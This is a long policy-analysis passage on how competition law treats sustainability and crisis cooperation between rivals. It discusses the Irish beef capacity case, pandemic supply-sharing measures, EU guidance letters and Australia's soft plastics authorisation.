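The Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *EU Competition Law and Agreements for Sustainability* describes a campaign to give social goals the same standing as environmental ones. The campaigners argued that farmers and workers cannot be expected to meet higher environmental standards while they struggle to make a living. They also complained that unclear law made some companies afraid to discuss living wages and gave others an excuse not to. The Commission's first draft of its guidelines had only environmental examples, but the final version mentions living wages and incomes and includes the fair-trade fruit and clothing cases.

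That improved clarity, but neither case needs the exception, because neither appreciably harms competition. The campaign did not change whose benefits count when an agreement raises prices. The Dutch, Austrian and UK rules go further by counting some benefits to citizens, but only environmental ones.

In its Superleague judgment, the Court of Justice included football players, who work for the clubs, among the users who must benefit. A lawyer could also argue from this that employees sometimes belong in the fair-share assessment. How far the argument would extend beyond sport is uncertain, because in sport the players are also part of what spectators pay to see.

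A broader reform would add up the gains and losses of consumers, workers and suppliers. In the hotel example, guests gain 60 cents a room and cleaners lose €1, so the agreement would fail. It should fail, but it already does under existing law. The reform would do less for living-wage agreements than its supporters might hope. If shoppers pay €10 million more and growers receive all of it, the total gain is zero, and it becomes negative once some shoppers stop buying. The agreement would pass only if higher wages brought some further benefit, or if the authority treated a euro as worth more to a poor grower than to a shopper.

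There are good reasons to value it that way, but deciding how much more it is worth is a political judgment. BEUC's objection to companies redistributing money would then apply to the authority too. Considering effects on workers could also make environmental agreements harder to approve, because jobs lost in a phase-out would count against them.

An alternative is to keep the consumer test but also reject any agreement that seriously harms workers, suppliers or small rivals if the firms could reasonably have avoided the harm. This safeguard would deal with the unnecessary €100,000 audit without requiring anyone to put a price on a grower's income. It would not help an agreement whose main benefits go to outsiders.

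### Evidence that the gap matters

Researchers could start by checking whether pay at Delivery Hero and Glovo rose faster after the cartel ended in 2022 than pay for similar jobs at other technology companies. If it did, the no-poach agreement had probably held it down. They could then check delivery prices to see whether customers suffered too, although the companies also divided national markets between them, which would make the effects hard to separate. Lower pay without higher prices would be evidence of a harm that a consumer test misses.

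Researchers could use the banana initiative to test whether voluntary commitments are enough. According to Fruchtportal's *A recent report underlines Ecuador's leadership in paying living wages*, each member had to buy at least half of its bananas for the German market as "living wage bananas" by 2025. Retailers could have met that target by switching to farms that already paid well, so researchers would need to compare changes in wages on participating farms with changes on similar farms that sell to other buyers. If pay rose no faster on the participating farms, the ban on compulsory surcharges might be keeping workers' pay down, though weak commitments could also explain the result.

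When authorities review an agreement, they could record how many small rivals left the market after the standard took effect and how many of those already met its environmental goal. Evidence is hardest to find on plans that firms dropped because nearly all the benefits would have gone to outsiders. An authority that gives informal advice could publish anonymised summaries of such plans, with the expected price rise and the number of people who would have gained.

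## Do emergencies justify looser rules?

Workers and suppliers often have the most to lose when an industry is in trouble, but a test built on consumers mostly leaves them out. Companies, and sometimes governments, then ask for looser competition rules. A crisis cartel is an agreement among rivals to cut capacity or share supply during a slump or an emergency. Article 101 has no special rule for crisis cartels, so they have to meet the same four conditions as any other restrictive agreement.

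Cutting capacity and sharing supply have opposite effects on buyers. In a long slump, firms with too many plants want to close some of them together, which tends to support prices. In a sudden shortage, rivals ask to pool information, stocks or transport so that more goods reach buyers. Since the 1990s, European authorities have grown stricter about agreements made in slumps, but in 2020 they took only weeks to relax their approach to shortages.

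### The Irish beef plan

In 1998, the consultancy McKinsey studied Ireland's beef processors for the government and the industry. These firms slaughter cattle and debone the meat. McKinsey recommended reducing their number from 20 to between four and six, according to the European Court of Justice's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008). The firms that stayed would compensate the ones that left. McKinsey estimated that this would save £18 million and that related efficiency measures would save another £14 million, according to the Irish Supreme Court's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2009).

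In May 2002, ten processors with about 93% of the market set up the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to carry out the plan. It would remove about 25% of processing capacity, enough for 420,000 cattle a year. In return for compensation, the firms that left would:

- take their plants out of use, and sell the equipment only outside the island of Ireland or to the remaining firms as backup or spare parts
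- keep the land free of beef processing for five years
- stay out of beef processing in Ireland for two years

The remaining firms would pay a levy of €2 for each animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each animal above it. They could still set their own prices and output. The industry had about 32% too much capacity at peak times, but the effects were not yet significant. The crisis was largely a forecast, with consultants expecting heavy losses later.

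BIDS told Ireland's Competition Authority about the plan, and the authority sued in June 2003. The High Court sided with BIDS in July 2006. According to the headnote of *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2006), the judge found that nothing in the plan fixed prices or shared out customers, and that the authority had not shown that the levy would significantly raise prices or reduce output. Imports made up 25% of Irish consumption, which suggested that new competitors could enter the market.

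The judge therefore did not need to decide whether the plan qualified for an exemption. According to the headnote, the judge thought the plan met the conditions of what is now Article 101(3), but the Court of Justice recorded that the judge thought it did not.

### Why good intentions did not help

The Competition Authority appealed, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the plan was a restriction by object. BIDS argued that it was not, because the remaining firms could meet demand and total output would not fall. Up to 90% of demand came from outside Ireland, and four large retailers in Ireland had strong bargaining power.

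In November 2008, the European Court of Justice ruled against BIDS. Without the plan, the processors could have raised their profits only by competing harder or merging. The plan let them avoid both and share the cost of making the market more concentrated. Even if they meant only to rescue their industry, that aim did not matter under Article 101(1) and could count only towards an exemption.

The Court also objected to particular terms. A processor that won 10,000 cattle from a rival would pay €110,000 in levies if they took it above its usual volume, compared with €20,000 if it stayed within that volume. This would discourage firms from growing. The limits on selling plants and using the land would keep out newcomers, because building a plant costs much more than taking over an existing one. The limits were temporary, but that too could matter only when considering an exemption. The Court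 took this point from the *Opinion of Advocate General Trstenjak* (2008), the independent advice it received before ruling.

The ruling is in tension with the Commission's 2023 guidelines, under which a well-supported green aim can raise doubt about whether an agreement restricts competition by object. The beef processors also had a legitimate aim, supported by two studies, but the Court considered it irrelevant at that stage.

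### What BIDS would have had to prove

The Irish Supreme Court sent the case back to the High Court in 2009 to decide on the exemption. It considered the plan far removed from more objectionable cartels, and did not think BIDS would have to calculate the exact value of the benefit to consumers. In 2010 the European Commission submitted observations, only the fourth time it had intervened this way before a national court, according to *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*, published by the CCPC, the Competition Authority's successor. In January 2011, BIDS withdrew its claim and agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs. No court ever decided whether the plan met Article 101(3).

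That June, the Competition Authority explained its view of the conditions in its *Notice on Agreements to Reduce Capacity* (2011). Firms have to know which plants will close, because savings depend on the costs of those plants and of the ones that take over their work. If firms volunteer to leave, an efficient plant may close while an inefficient one survives. Firms must also show that ordinary closures, mergers or agreements to specialise would not solve the problem within a reasonable time.

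The fair-share test would have been particularly difficult to meet. Closing plants saves mainly fixed costs, which do not depend on output, whereas firms generally set prices according to the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose a processor handles 100,000 cattle a year, with fixed costs of €10 million and a further cost of €100 per animal, so its average cost is €200. If it takes over 50,000 more cattle from a plant that closes, its average cost falls to about €172, even after both levies. But the cost of handling one more animal rises from €100 to €111. The processor becomes more profitable but has less reason to cut its prices.

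Fixed costs matter to buyers in the long run, because a firm that cannot cover them will eventually close. BIDS could have argued that an orderly exit was better than a series of bankruptcies. But if the plants were going to close anyway, the agreement's only benefit was that they would close sooner. Farmers could also have lost out, since fewer processors would have competed to buy their cattle.

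### Why fibre and brick makers got exemptions

The European Commission had approved similar agreements before. Europe's main makers of synthetic fibres agreed in October 1982 to cut capacity by half a million tonnes, according to Hansard (1983), the record of debates in the British Parliament. The Commission exempted this agreement in 1984. Their earlier agreement, from 1978, had met objections, as a minister explained in Hansard (1980). In 1994 the Commission also exempted an agreement among Dutch brick makers to reduce capacity.

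In both cases the Commission considered the overcapacity structural, meaning that it came from lasting changes or years of overinvestment and would not disappear when the economy recovered. Fibre makers had a good case that theirs was structural. According to the European Commission, the industry was using well below 70% of its polyester capacity in 1983. The Commission had restricted state aid to fibre makers since 1977 and had renewed the restrictions three times. It expected the remaining fibre plants to run closer to full capacity and buyers to benefit from a healthier industry that still competed. It also saw an advantage in coordinating the closures, which would soften the effect on workers.

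These exemptions are consistent with the beef ruling, because the Commission accepted that both agreements restricted competition and needed an exemption. They suggest that BIDS might have obtained one in 1994. The Competition Authority regards them as poor guides to the current law. The decisions are short, at 55 and 45 paragraphs, and contain little economic analysis. The Commission also seemed to ask whether the restrictions were indispensable to reducing capacity, when it should have asked whether they were indispensable to benefits that consumers would share. The indispensability test in Article 210a has the same weakness.

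The authority would also drop the distinction between structural and temporary overcapacity, fearing that judges would treat structural cases too generously. The Commission kept the distinction, at least in outline. According to Oxera (2018), it argued in its submission in the beef case that market forces should normally remove unnecessary capacity, and that joint action might be justified only if the problem is structural.

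Konrad (2002), a member of the European Parliament, pointed out in the parliamentary question *Anticompetitive forming of a cartel within the Netherlands brick industry* that the brick exemption covered only common bricks, while Dutch firms made almost only the more expensive facing bricks. Konrad alleged that the firms had extended the cartel to facing bricks and that prices had risen. This is one politician's accusation, not a finding, but it shows that a product limit gives little protection if nobody checks that firms keep to it.

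Some capacity agreements leave more competition than the beef plan did. In a steel scheme that the European Commission considered under the separate Coal and Steel Treaty, firms that closed plants would have paid the other parties 100 ECU (the predecessor of the euro) for each tonne of capacity they added over the next five years. That penalised new capacity, whereas the beef plan's higher levy penalised extra sales even from a half-empty plant.

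### Sharing supply in the pandemic

In spring 2020, hospitals were running short of medicines for intensive care and shoppers were emptying supermarket shelves. On 8 April the European Commission published a temporary framework for cooperation between competitors on scarce essential goods, chiefly medicines and medical equipment. The Commission said it would not treat such cooperation as an enforcement priority if it was necessary to increase output and deal with a shortage, was temporary, and went no further than needed. Firms had to record their contacts and agreements and give the records to the Commission on request.

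The same day, the Commission sent a comfort letter, an informal assurance that a plan raises no concern, to Medicines for Europe, which represents makers of generic drugs. It was the first such letter since firms had to start judging their own agreements in 2004. The manufacturers wanted to coordinate production and stocks so that they did not all make the same medicine while another ran out. The Commission agreed on several conditions:

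- Any manufacturer could take part.
- The companies had to keep minutes of meetings and send the Commission copies of their agreements.
- They could exchange confidential information only where the project needed it.
- They could not discuss prices, or use the project to raise prices by more than their costs had risen.

A second letter, in March 2021, concerned an event held that month at which vaccine makers could meet companies with spare production capacity or materials. Direct competitors could share the information needed to solve supply problems, but not their prices, costs or sales plans for competing products. The Commission withdrew the framework in October 2022.

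The UK went further and suspended its ban on anticompetitive agreements for certain kinds of cooperation. Ministers can do this through an exclusion order if there are exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. The grocery order of March 2020 allowed supermarkets to share information about stocks, coordinate opening hours and purchase limits, and lend one another staff, vans and depots. They could not share information about costs or prices, and they had to notify the government of their agreements. The government revoked the order in October 2020.

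An exclusion order gives firms better protection than a comfort letter. A court cannot find that an agreement covered by the order breached the UK ban, but it can disagree with the Commission's informal view of EU law. (EU law still applied in the UK until the end of 2020, so the supermarkets were not completely safe either.)

### Were the limits enough?

The limits on goods and topics mattered because information about a shortage is also useful to a cartel. A drug maker that knows its rivals have sold out can raise its price without agreeing anything with them. A ban on discussing prices cannot prevent this, so the limit on price increases in the Medicines for Europe letter was an important addition. The supermarkets' order had no equivalent limit, although a shop that raised prices in the first weeks of the pandemic would have attracted bad publicity.

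The gains to buyers were also easier to see. A hospital that received a scarce sedative benefited directly, so nobody had to run a survey or decide whether benefits to people other than the buyers should count. The beef processors would have needed a long argument to show that closing a plant would lead to lower beef prices.

No authority appears to have fined firms for misusing the pandemic measures. This is only modest evidence that the limits worked, because secret collusion can go undiscovered for many years, as the carmakers' recycling cartel did. It is also hard to tell how much the measures helped, because manufacturers had their own reasons to produce more of a drug that every hospital wanted, and nobody can know how much they would have produced without talking to one another.

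### Exemptions that outlast the emergency

The main objection to emergency exemptions is that firms get used to them. *Crisis Cartels* collects the papers from a debate the OECD held in February 2011, a month after BIDS gave up. They include submissions from the United States and Japan, which had both tried such exemptions on a large scale.

In 1933, during the Great Depression, the US National Industrial Recovery Act allowed industries to write codes of "fair competition", many of which limited output or set minimum prices. The Supreme Court struck down the system in May 1935, but oil companies that had begun jointly buying surplus petrol to keep prices up continued doing so into 1936. In 1940 the Court reinstated their convictions for price fixing and rejected the excuse that officials had known about the programme.

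The economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argued in 2004 that collusion also persisted in other industries after 1935 because the government seldom enforced antitrust law. They thought the collusion, together with policies that raised wages, did much to slow the recovery. Gauti Eggertsson argued in 2012 that the codes had helped the economy by ending expectations of falling prices. His argument applies to raising prices across a whole economy during deflation, so it would not support an exemption for a single industry today.

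Japan legalised depression cartels in 1953 and did not abolish the exemption until 1999. The number of exempt cartels of all kinds passed 1,000 in the mid-1960s, when the economy was growing very quickly. Most of these were for small businesses or exporters, so the figure overstates the use of the depression exemption. A 1978 law on depressed industries follows the pattern more closely. It was to last five years, and in 1983 the government replaced it with another temporary measure, which lasted until 1988.

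In October 2001, after mad cow disease had reduced demand for beef, French farmers' and slaughterers' federations agreed on minimum prices and a halt to imports, with encouragement from the agriculture minister. They assured the European Commission that the agreement would end that November, then secretly continued it. The Commission fined them in 2003 but reduced the fines because of the crisis.

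Supporters of emergency cooperation can reply that these schemes restricted prices or output, so their members profited for as long as the schemes lasted, while the drug makers and supermarkets had less to gain from continuing theirs. Once shelves were full again, a supermarket had little reason to lend a rival its vans. The pandemic measures did end, although the Commission kept its framework for more than two years, well after the worst shortages.

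But governments soon returned to the idea. The UK relaxed the rules again in September 2021 so that oil companies could share information while drivers queued for petrol. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the EU's competition authorities announced that they would tolerate necessary and temporary cooperation to deal with shortages. Each measure responded to a new disruption rather than extending an old exemption. Still, firms may come to expect relief in every crisis and put less effort into holding spare stock.

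An exemption is easier to end if the emergency can be measured by something firms do not control, such as the number of days' supply left in hospitals. A slump is harder to measure, because an industry's low profits may be due to overcapacity, poor management or ordinary competition. Measurement is harder still when the emergency is a forecast, as it was for the beef processors and would be for AI developers who cite a future danger, because firms can always argue that the worst is yet to come.

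## Approval in advance or self-assessment

During the pandemic, drug makers and supermarkets got an official answer on whether they could cooperate before or soon after they began. Most firms in the EU start without one because they assess their own agreements. Australian firms can do the same or apply for authorisation, which is official permission given before an agreement takes effect.

The choice of procedure affects who can see an agreement in time to object to it. Under self-assessment, the firms and their lawyers may be the only people who know the agreement exists. In Australia, an application for authorisation goes on a public register, where suppliers, rivals and campaigners can read it.

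### Why the EU gave up notification

The EU used to have a system of advance approval. Under Regulation 17, which the Council adopted in 1962, only the Commission could exempt an agreement under what is now Article 101(3), and firms had to notify it of their plans to get an exemption. Notification also protected them from fines while they waited for an answer, so cautious firms had a reason to notify even agreements that were probably harmless.

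By 1967 the European Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases, according to its *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999). It reduced the backlog by exempting whole categories of agreement and by sending firms comfort letters instead of adopting formal decisions. Eventually it closed more than 90% of notified cases informally.

Before granting a formal exemption, the Commission had to publish a summary of the agreement and give outsiders at least a month to comment. This process took more than two years for CECED's washing-machine agreement. But the Commission cleared most agreements by comfort letter, which it could send without consulting anyone.

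Notification also uncovered few harmful agreements. Companies that were secretly fixing prices had no reason to notify the Commission. In 35 years the Commission prohibited only nine notified agreements that nobody had complained about. That figure understates what the system achieved, because the Commission sometimes persuaded firms to change an agreement before clearing it.

In a passage reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission concluded that making the notification system work would take "enormous resources" and impose heavy costs on companies. Regulation 1/2003 therefore abolished notification from May 2004 and allowed national authorities and courts to apply Article 101(3) themselves.

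### What firms can still ask the Commission for

Regulation 1/2003 left the Commission one formal way to clear an agreement. If the EU's public interest requires it, the Commission can declare that the ban in Article 101 does not apply, and national courts may not contradict that decision. But firms have no right to apply for such a declaration, and the Commission appears never to have made one.

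Firms can ask the Commission for a guidance letter, but only on a novel or unresolved question, and the Commission can decline. As the law firm De Brauw (2025) explains, the letter gives the Commission's observations on the facts the firms present, to help them with their own assessment. The letter does not bind a court, so a customer or supplier can still sue.

The Commission made these letters somewhat easier to obtain in October 2022, but according to De Brauw, companies seem to have submitted no sustainability plans for almost three years afterwards. The Commission sent its first two letters on 9 July 2025. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* notes that this was the first formal use of a notice from 2004. The pandemic comfort letters were issued outside that notice. In late December 2025, De Brauw still knew of only the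 two July letters.

One letter went to APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group. Container terminal operators in the EU wanted to buy battery-electric equipment together and agree on common specifications. PYMNTS reports that the Commission accepted the plan on condition that the operators capped their pooled demand and kept participation open and voluntary. Without a cap, a large enough group of buyers could push the price below the competitive level, and manufacturers might then invest less in new equipment.

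The other letter concerned carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group. The patents cover technology that a car must use to comply with a communications standard. According to Noerr's *Update on Licensing Negotiation Groups* (2025), the members were BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Thyssenkrupp, and Germany's Bundeskartellamt had already said in June 2024 that it would tolerate the group. The Commission's conditions included open membership, a limit on the members' market share and restrictions on exchanging sensitive information.

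Patent holders stand to lose if the carmakers bargain well, and they doubted that the carmakers' negotiation group was needed. ip fray's *EU Commission issues comfort letter to Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group* (2025) reports that most of the industry already had licences through Avanci, which licenses many companies' patents together, and that there was hardly any litigation. If so, the group's main effect might be to lower the price of licences. The patent holders could at least argue about the plan in public, because the Bundeskartellamt had announced its view a year earlier. But they had no right to see the carmakers' request to the Commission or comment on it.

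Lawyers disagree about how well the procedure worked. Steptoe's *Guidance in Uncharted Territory* praises the Commission for engaging early and relatively quickly. Mondaq's *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* attributes the time taken to the complexity of the agreements and hopes the process will be streamlined. A more basic limitation for firms planning a costly environmental agreement is that the letters offer little help in calculating a fair share. The agreements they cover had caps on size and limits on information, which help to keep an agreement from restricting competition in the first place.

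### The Australian test

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can authorise an agreement if it is satisfied that the benefit to the public outweighs the harm. An authorisation protects the firms from legal action, including claims by private parties, under the competition rules it covers (ACCC, 2023). It usually has an expiry date and can have conditions.

The Australian test resembles the view that benefits to society as a whole should count, and it is not limited to environmental benefits. This makes the Australian and EU procedures hard to compare by their results. If an agreement fails in the EU but passes in Australia, the reason may be that the ACCC counts more benefits rather than that it consults more people. The EU could adopt a public register and still require that consumers be fully compensated.

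### The soft plastics scheme

REDcycle, an Australian recycling programme, collected soft plastic such as shopping bags and food wrappers in supermarkets. It broke down in late 2022 and left a stockpile. On 16 November 2022 Coles asked the ACCC for permission to work on the problem with its rivals Woolworths and Aldi. The ACCC gave them interim authorisation nine days later and took until June 2023 to reach a final decision.

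In 2025, Soft Plastic Stewardship Australia (SPSA), a non-profit company created by food brands and retailers, applied for authorisation of a more permanent scheme on behalf of itself, the three supermarkets, Nestlé, Mars and McCormick. The ACCC published the application, the submissions and both its decisions on the register.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 March | SPSA applies for an eight-year authorisation |
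| 12 June | SPSA replies to 56 submissions from 50 parties |
| 11 August | The ACCC publishes a draft decision with two conditions |
| 25 August | An environmental group, Zero Waste Victoria, asks for a conference |
| 19 September | Supporters and objectors meet the ACCC in Sydney and online |
| 12 November | The ACCC grants authorisation with further conditions |
| 3 December | Last day to ask a tribunal to review the decision |
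| 4 December | Authorisation takes effect and runs until 4 December 2033 |

Participants would pay a levy based on how much soft plastic packaging they put on the consumer market, and could pass the cost on to shoppers. SPSA's chair told the conference that the levy was less than one cent a pack for most items. Even so, competing supermarkets and food makers would be agreeing to pay a common cost, so they wanted protection from cartel rules.

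In its draft decision, the ACCC (2025) found that the scheme would probably keep some plastic out of landfill, and that this outweighed any harm to competition. It proposed to require public reporting on the scheme's performance and to ban exclusive contracts with recycling plants, which could have left a rival collection scheme with nowhere to send its plastic. The ACCC did not accept every benefit SPSA claimed. According to Zero Waste Victoria (2025), it thought the scheme was unlikely to lead to more research or innovation in uses for recycled plastic.

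### What the objectors asked for and got

Zero Waste Victoria supported recycling soft plastic but objected to how SPSA would run the scheme. SPSA's constitution provided for up to ten directors and up to two independent ones, so the companies could have left the independent seats empty. It also allowed directors to vote on matters in which they had an interest. Zero Waste Victoria wanted at least half the board to be independent and directors with a conflict of interest to abstain.

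The group also opposed a plan to credit Coles and Woolworths with A$16 million over eight years for dealing with REDcycle's stockpile. It argued that the levy would reimburse the two largest supermarkets for past costs at the expense of shoppers and smaller competitors. SPSA replied that many brands had printed REDcycle's logo on their packaging without paying for collection, and that they should share the cost.

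Some of these objections depended on outsiders reading documents carefully. According to the conference record published by the ACCC (2025), Zero Waste Victoria compared the constitution in SPSA's application with the version on the charity regulator's website and said that a clause allowing payments to members appeared only in the application's version. A regulator might have found the discrepancy too, but it would have needed a reason to compare the two.

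The final conditions went further than the draft. Packaging News' *Soft plastics recycling scheme* lists at least two independent directors, independent reviews in the third and seventh years, annual public reporting and the ban on exclusive contracts. The Australian Marine Conservation Society's *ACCC approves flawed soft plastics scheme, flags virtually no environmental benefit* (2025) adds that the ACCC had strengthened the reporting requirements.

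These were modest gains. In June, Soft Plastic Stewardship Australia (2025) had already promised the two reviews, so the ACCC only made that promise enforceable. The independent directors are now compulsory, but industry can still outvote them. Companies may pass on the levy, the authorisation lasts the full eight years, and none of the reported conditions rules out the A$16 million credit.

The objectors' larger complaint was that the scheme would do little about the amount of plastic. The Australian Marine Conservation Society expects it to recycle less than 5% of the soft plastic that consumers receive. The ACCC could reasonably approve it anyway, since it was not choosing the best recycling policy for Australia, and even a small environmental benefit can outweigh a smaller harm to competition.

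But the ACCC did have to decide what would happen without the scheme. SPSA compared its plan with the existing situation, in which Australia recovered only about 1% of soft plastic. Boomerang Alliance, an association of environmental groups, argued in its *Response to Soft Plastic Stewardship Australia Response* (2025) that a compulsory scheme was likely, which would make the voluntary one look less valuable. It therefore wanted a shorter authorisation. The recycling company iQRenew wanted a long one because its investors needed time to recover their money.

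The ACCC said that its decision did not prevent or delay new laws. That is legally true, but Boomerang Alliance feared that industry would use the scheme to argue against such laws, much as Schinkel and Treuren predict.

### Three American procedures

In the US, firms can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. The department publishes its answer and usually the request, but outsiders have no right to comment beforehand. The letter does not protect firms from lawsuits by customers or competitors.

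Joint research ventures can instead use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. They notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, and a short public notice lists the venture's members and purpose. If someone later wins a lawsuit over conduct the notice covers, the members pay actual damages instead of triple damages. Neither agency has to approve the venture, so the notice is not evidence that it is harmless.

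The Defense Production Act gives firms more protection but involves the government much more closely. Federal officials can invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement that supports national defence, which can include preparing for an emergency. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Officials attend meetings and keep records, and firms that stay within the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. This resembles the pandemic arrangements in Europe more than Australian authorisation, because the government starts the process and takes part throughout.

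### Speed, cost and secrecy

| Procedure | Who sees the plan before clearance | Right of outsiders to comment | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU formal exemption, before 2004 | The Commission, and the public in summary | Yes | Yes |
| EU self-assessment | No official clearance | No | No |
| EU guidance letter | The Commission | No | No |
| Australian authorisation | The public, except for confidential details | Yes | Yes |
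| US business review letter | The Justice Department | No | No |
| US Defense Production Act agreement | Officials, and the public in part | In part | Yes, within the agreement |

Self-assessment is quickest because firms do not have to wait for approval. The soft plastics scheme took almost eight months to get final authorisation. Interim authorisation can shorten the wait, as it did for the supermarkets in 2022, but the ACCC then has to decide before most outsiders can comment.

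Advance approval takes a lot of the authority's resources if many firms seek it. Australia's competition authority assessed 26 applications in the year to June 2024, excluding mergers (ACCC and AER, 2024). The EU's economy is about eleven times as large as Australia's, so the same rate would produce nearly 300 a year, many times the number of antitrust enforcement decisions the Commission now adopts.

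A procedure only for sustainability agreements would be more manageable. *ACCC releases final guide on sustainability collaborations* reports that around a third of Australian authorisation applications in 2024 involved environmental benefits. As a rough estimate, a similar share in the EU would mean about 100 applications a year, some of which national authorities could take. Better publicity might increase the number. When UN Global Compact Network Australia (2024) consulted businesses about sustainability projects, only half of the participants knew that authorisation existed.

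The Australian figures also suggest that advance approval need not produce a backlog like the one under Regulation 17. Australian firms can skip authorisation if they are confident that an agreement is lawful, whereas under Regulation 17 a restrictive agreement generally needed a Commission exemption even if it easily met the conditions. A voluntary procedure therefore attracts fewer harmless agreements, but it also lets overconfident firms avoid scrutiny.

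A firm may not want competitors to read about a new process or a planned investment, but outsiders learn less from a public register that omits those details. Firms that need certainty before they begin, including AI developers, may still accept publicity in return for protection from lawsuits. A guidance letter involves less publicity but also gives them less protection.

### Mistakes that each procedure allows

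Firms that assess their own agreements may abandon a lawful project because they misunderstand the law, or go ahead with a harmful one. Their lawyers are paid to protect them from liability, not to protect the interests of a recycling company or a small competitor. Outsiders can complain only once they find out about the agreement, and by then the competitor may have closed.

An authority can also make mistakes, and a wrong authorisation is harder to undo than a wrong self-assessment because it takes away other people's right to sue. Conditions and an expiry date limit the damage. The ACCC will have to review the soft plastics scheme again in 2033 if its members want to continue, whereas firms under self-assessment can leave an outdated agreement in place until someone challenges it.

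Neither procedure stops firms from colluding in secret. The detergent makers probably would not have disclosed their plan to keep prices stable in an application for a green programme. Supervision might have made it riskier to discuss prices at the programme's meetings. When the ACCC renewed the supermarkets' earlier soft plastics authorisation, it required them to submit minutes and quarterly progress reports. But companies can leave price discussions out of the minutes or hold them elsewhere.

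Consultation also favours people with a strong interest in the result. Recyclers, councils, food companies and environmental groups attended the soft plastics conference, but no general consumer organisation did. That is understandable, because the levy is less than a cent a pack and hardly any shopper would take the time to contest it. Shoppers had some representation, since the environmental groups objected to passing on the cost, but those groups were mainly concerned with plastic.

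### Testing whether consultation helps

In the soft plastics case, the conditions became stricter after outsiders objected, but the ACCC might have found the problems without them. Even the draft conditions came after the first 56 submissions, so it is unclear whether ACCC staff or outsiders first thought of those conditions.

An authority could test whether consultation improves its decisions by asking staff to list the harms they expect and the conditions they would impose before they read any submissions, then comparing that list with the final decision. If outsiders regularly supplied facts that led to new conditions, consultation would be improving on the authority's own work. If the decision hardly differed from the list, a confidential review might do nearly as well in less time.

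Researchers comparing consultation with self-assessment would also need to know what the firms' own lawyers had noticed. Applicants could give an independent researcher the assessment they made before applying, although many would refuse because legal advice is confidential. Researchers could instead compare similar voluntary schemes in Australia and Europe. The Dutch and Belgian packaging schemes that SPSA cited as models are both compulsory, so they would be poor comparisons.

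The added conditions also have to prevent a real harm. The reviews of the soft plastics scheme in its third and seventh years could examine whether the independent directors ever changed a decision on the levy, and whether recyclers outside the scheme could still get enough plastic. If the directors changed nothing and outside recyclers lost their supply, the conditions the objectors won would have done little to protect competition.

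## Are competition authorities fit to judge public benefits?

Under any of these procedures, a competition authority may have to decide whether cleaner air is worth a higher price. Most of its staff are lawyers and economists who study prices, output and market shares, and they may not know enough about pollution to judge well. Hiring an atmospheric chemist might make the decision more accurate, but there would still be a problem of democratic legitimacy, because nobody elected the staff to decide that one group should lose money for another's benefit.

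### What outside experts can settle

Competition authorities already rely on outside experts. The ACM used an energy research centre to assess the effects of closing coal plants, and an agricultural economist to assess the cost of better chicken. *Struggling with Article 101(3) TFEU* (Brook, 2019) describes an earlier case, from 2011, in which the Dutch authority said that shrimp fishers could jointly limit overfishing, but only as far as was indispensable to address problems that scientific studies had identified. The authority found that the shrimp population was not in danger at the time, though limits might become necessary later.

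Biologists could answer the main question there, whether shrimp were becoming scarce. A vet can say whether chickens with more space are healthier, and an engineer can estimate how many accidents a safety standard would prevent, but neither can say how much buyers should have to pay for the improvement. Official pollution prices help, but the ACM had such prices in the coal case and still had to decide whose benefits to count.

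In *Social Considerations*, Heinemann argues that competition law is effective because authorities apply it only to economic arguments, and warns against making them draw up a full economic and social balance sheet. This is a good reason to limit what an authority must assess. But requiring full compensation does not avoid the difficulty, because the authority must still value cleaner air, even if for fewer people.

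### What the treaties ask for

Christopher Townley, a legal scholar, argued in a 2009 book that public policy has a place in what is now Article 101. According to the summary posted by Petit (2009) in *New Book Out*, he argues that authorities should sometimes consider goals such as public health and the environment, and that they were already doing so, but incoherently and partly by distorting their analysis of consumer welfare. Townley has used the example of supermarkets that agree to raise the price of cheap alcohol to reduce binge drinking. Under a consumer test, the higher price counts as harm, even though the agreement depends on it to reduce drinking.

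Townley's side relies on clauses in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union that require the EU to pursue certain goals in all its policies, such as protecting the environment (Article 11) and human health (Article 168). Anna Gerbrandy, a Dutch competition scholar, starts from a broader clause in the Treaty on European Union, which commits the EU to a "highly competitive social market economy". In *Rethinking Competition Law within the European Economic Constitution*, Gerbrandy (2019) asks whether the shift to a more economic approach has cut competition law off from society's problems. Gerbrandy (2020) calls competition law inadequate to address those problems and proposes reconsidering its place in the EU's constitution.

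Dolmans (2021) goes further in *Sustainability Agreements and Antitrust*, arguing that Article 191(2) leaves the Commission "no choice" but to make polluters pay. This overstates the clause, which sets principles for the EU's environmental policy. Dolmans also needs Article 11 to extend those principles to competition policy. None of these clauses specifies which institution should decide when two goals conflict.

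Edith Loozen, a Dutch competition lawyer, thinks that legislators should decide. Loozen (2018), in *Strict competition enforcement is the way forward*, rejects four ways of making room for sustainability:

- weighing it against competition under Article 101(3), using a broad idea of welfare
- weighing it there only if firms prove a net gain in figures
- treating it as a legitimate aim that takes an agreement outside Article 101(1)
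- letting a government make a private agreement binding on a whole industry

Loozen argues that the state should supply regulation where there is too little of it, and that a government that wants to shield firms from competition law has to set out its own policy properly rather than just approve whatever the firms have agreed. Luc Peeperkorn, for many years a competition official at the Commission, similarly argued in a 2021 article that competition policy should not be a stopgap for missing regulation.

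Giorgio Monti, another competition scholar, looks for options between these positions. According to Colangelo, Monti finds the strict view too conservative because it dismisses what companies could add to regulation.

The legitimacy argument for the strict view is strong but incomplete, because an authority that blocks an agreement also leaves somebody with a loss. Dolmans asks why producers and consumers should be free to impose costs on people who do not consume the product. A defender of the strict view can answer that legislators chose to ban restrictive agreements but did not choose the price increase that a particular group of firms wants. This answer is weaker where legislators have also adopted an environmental target that the agreement would help to meet.

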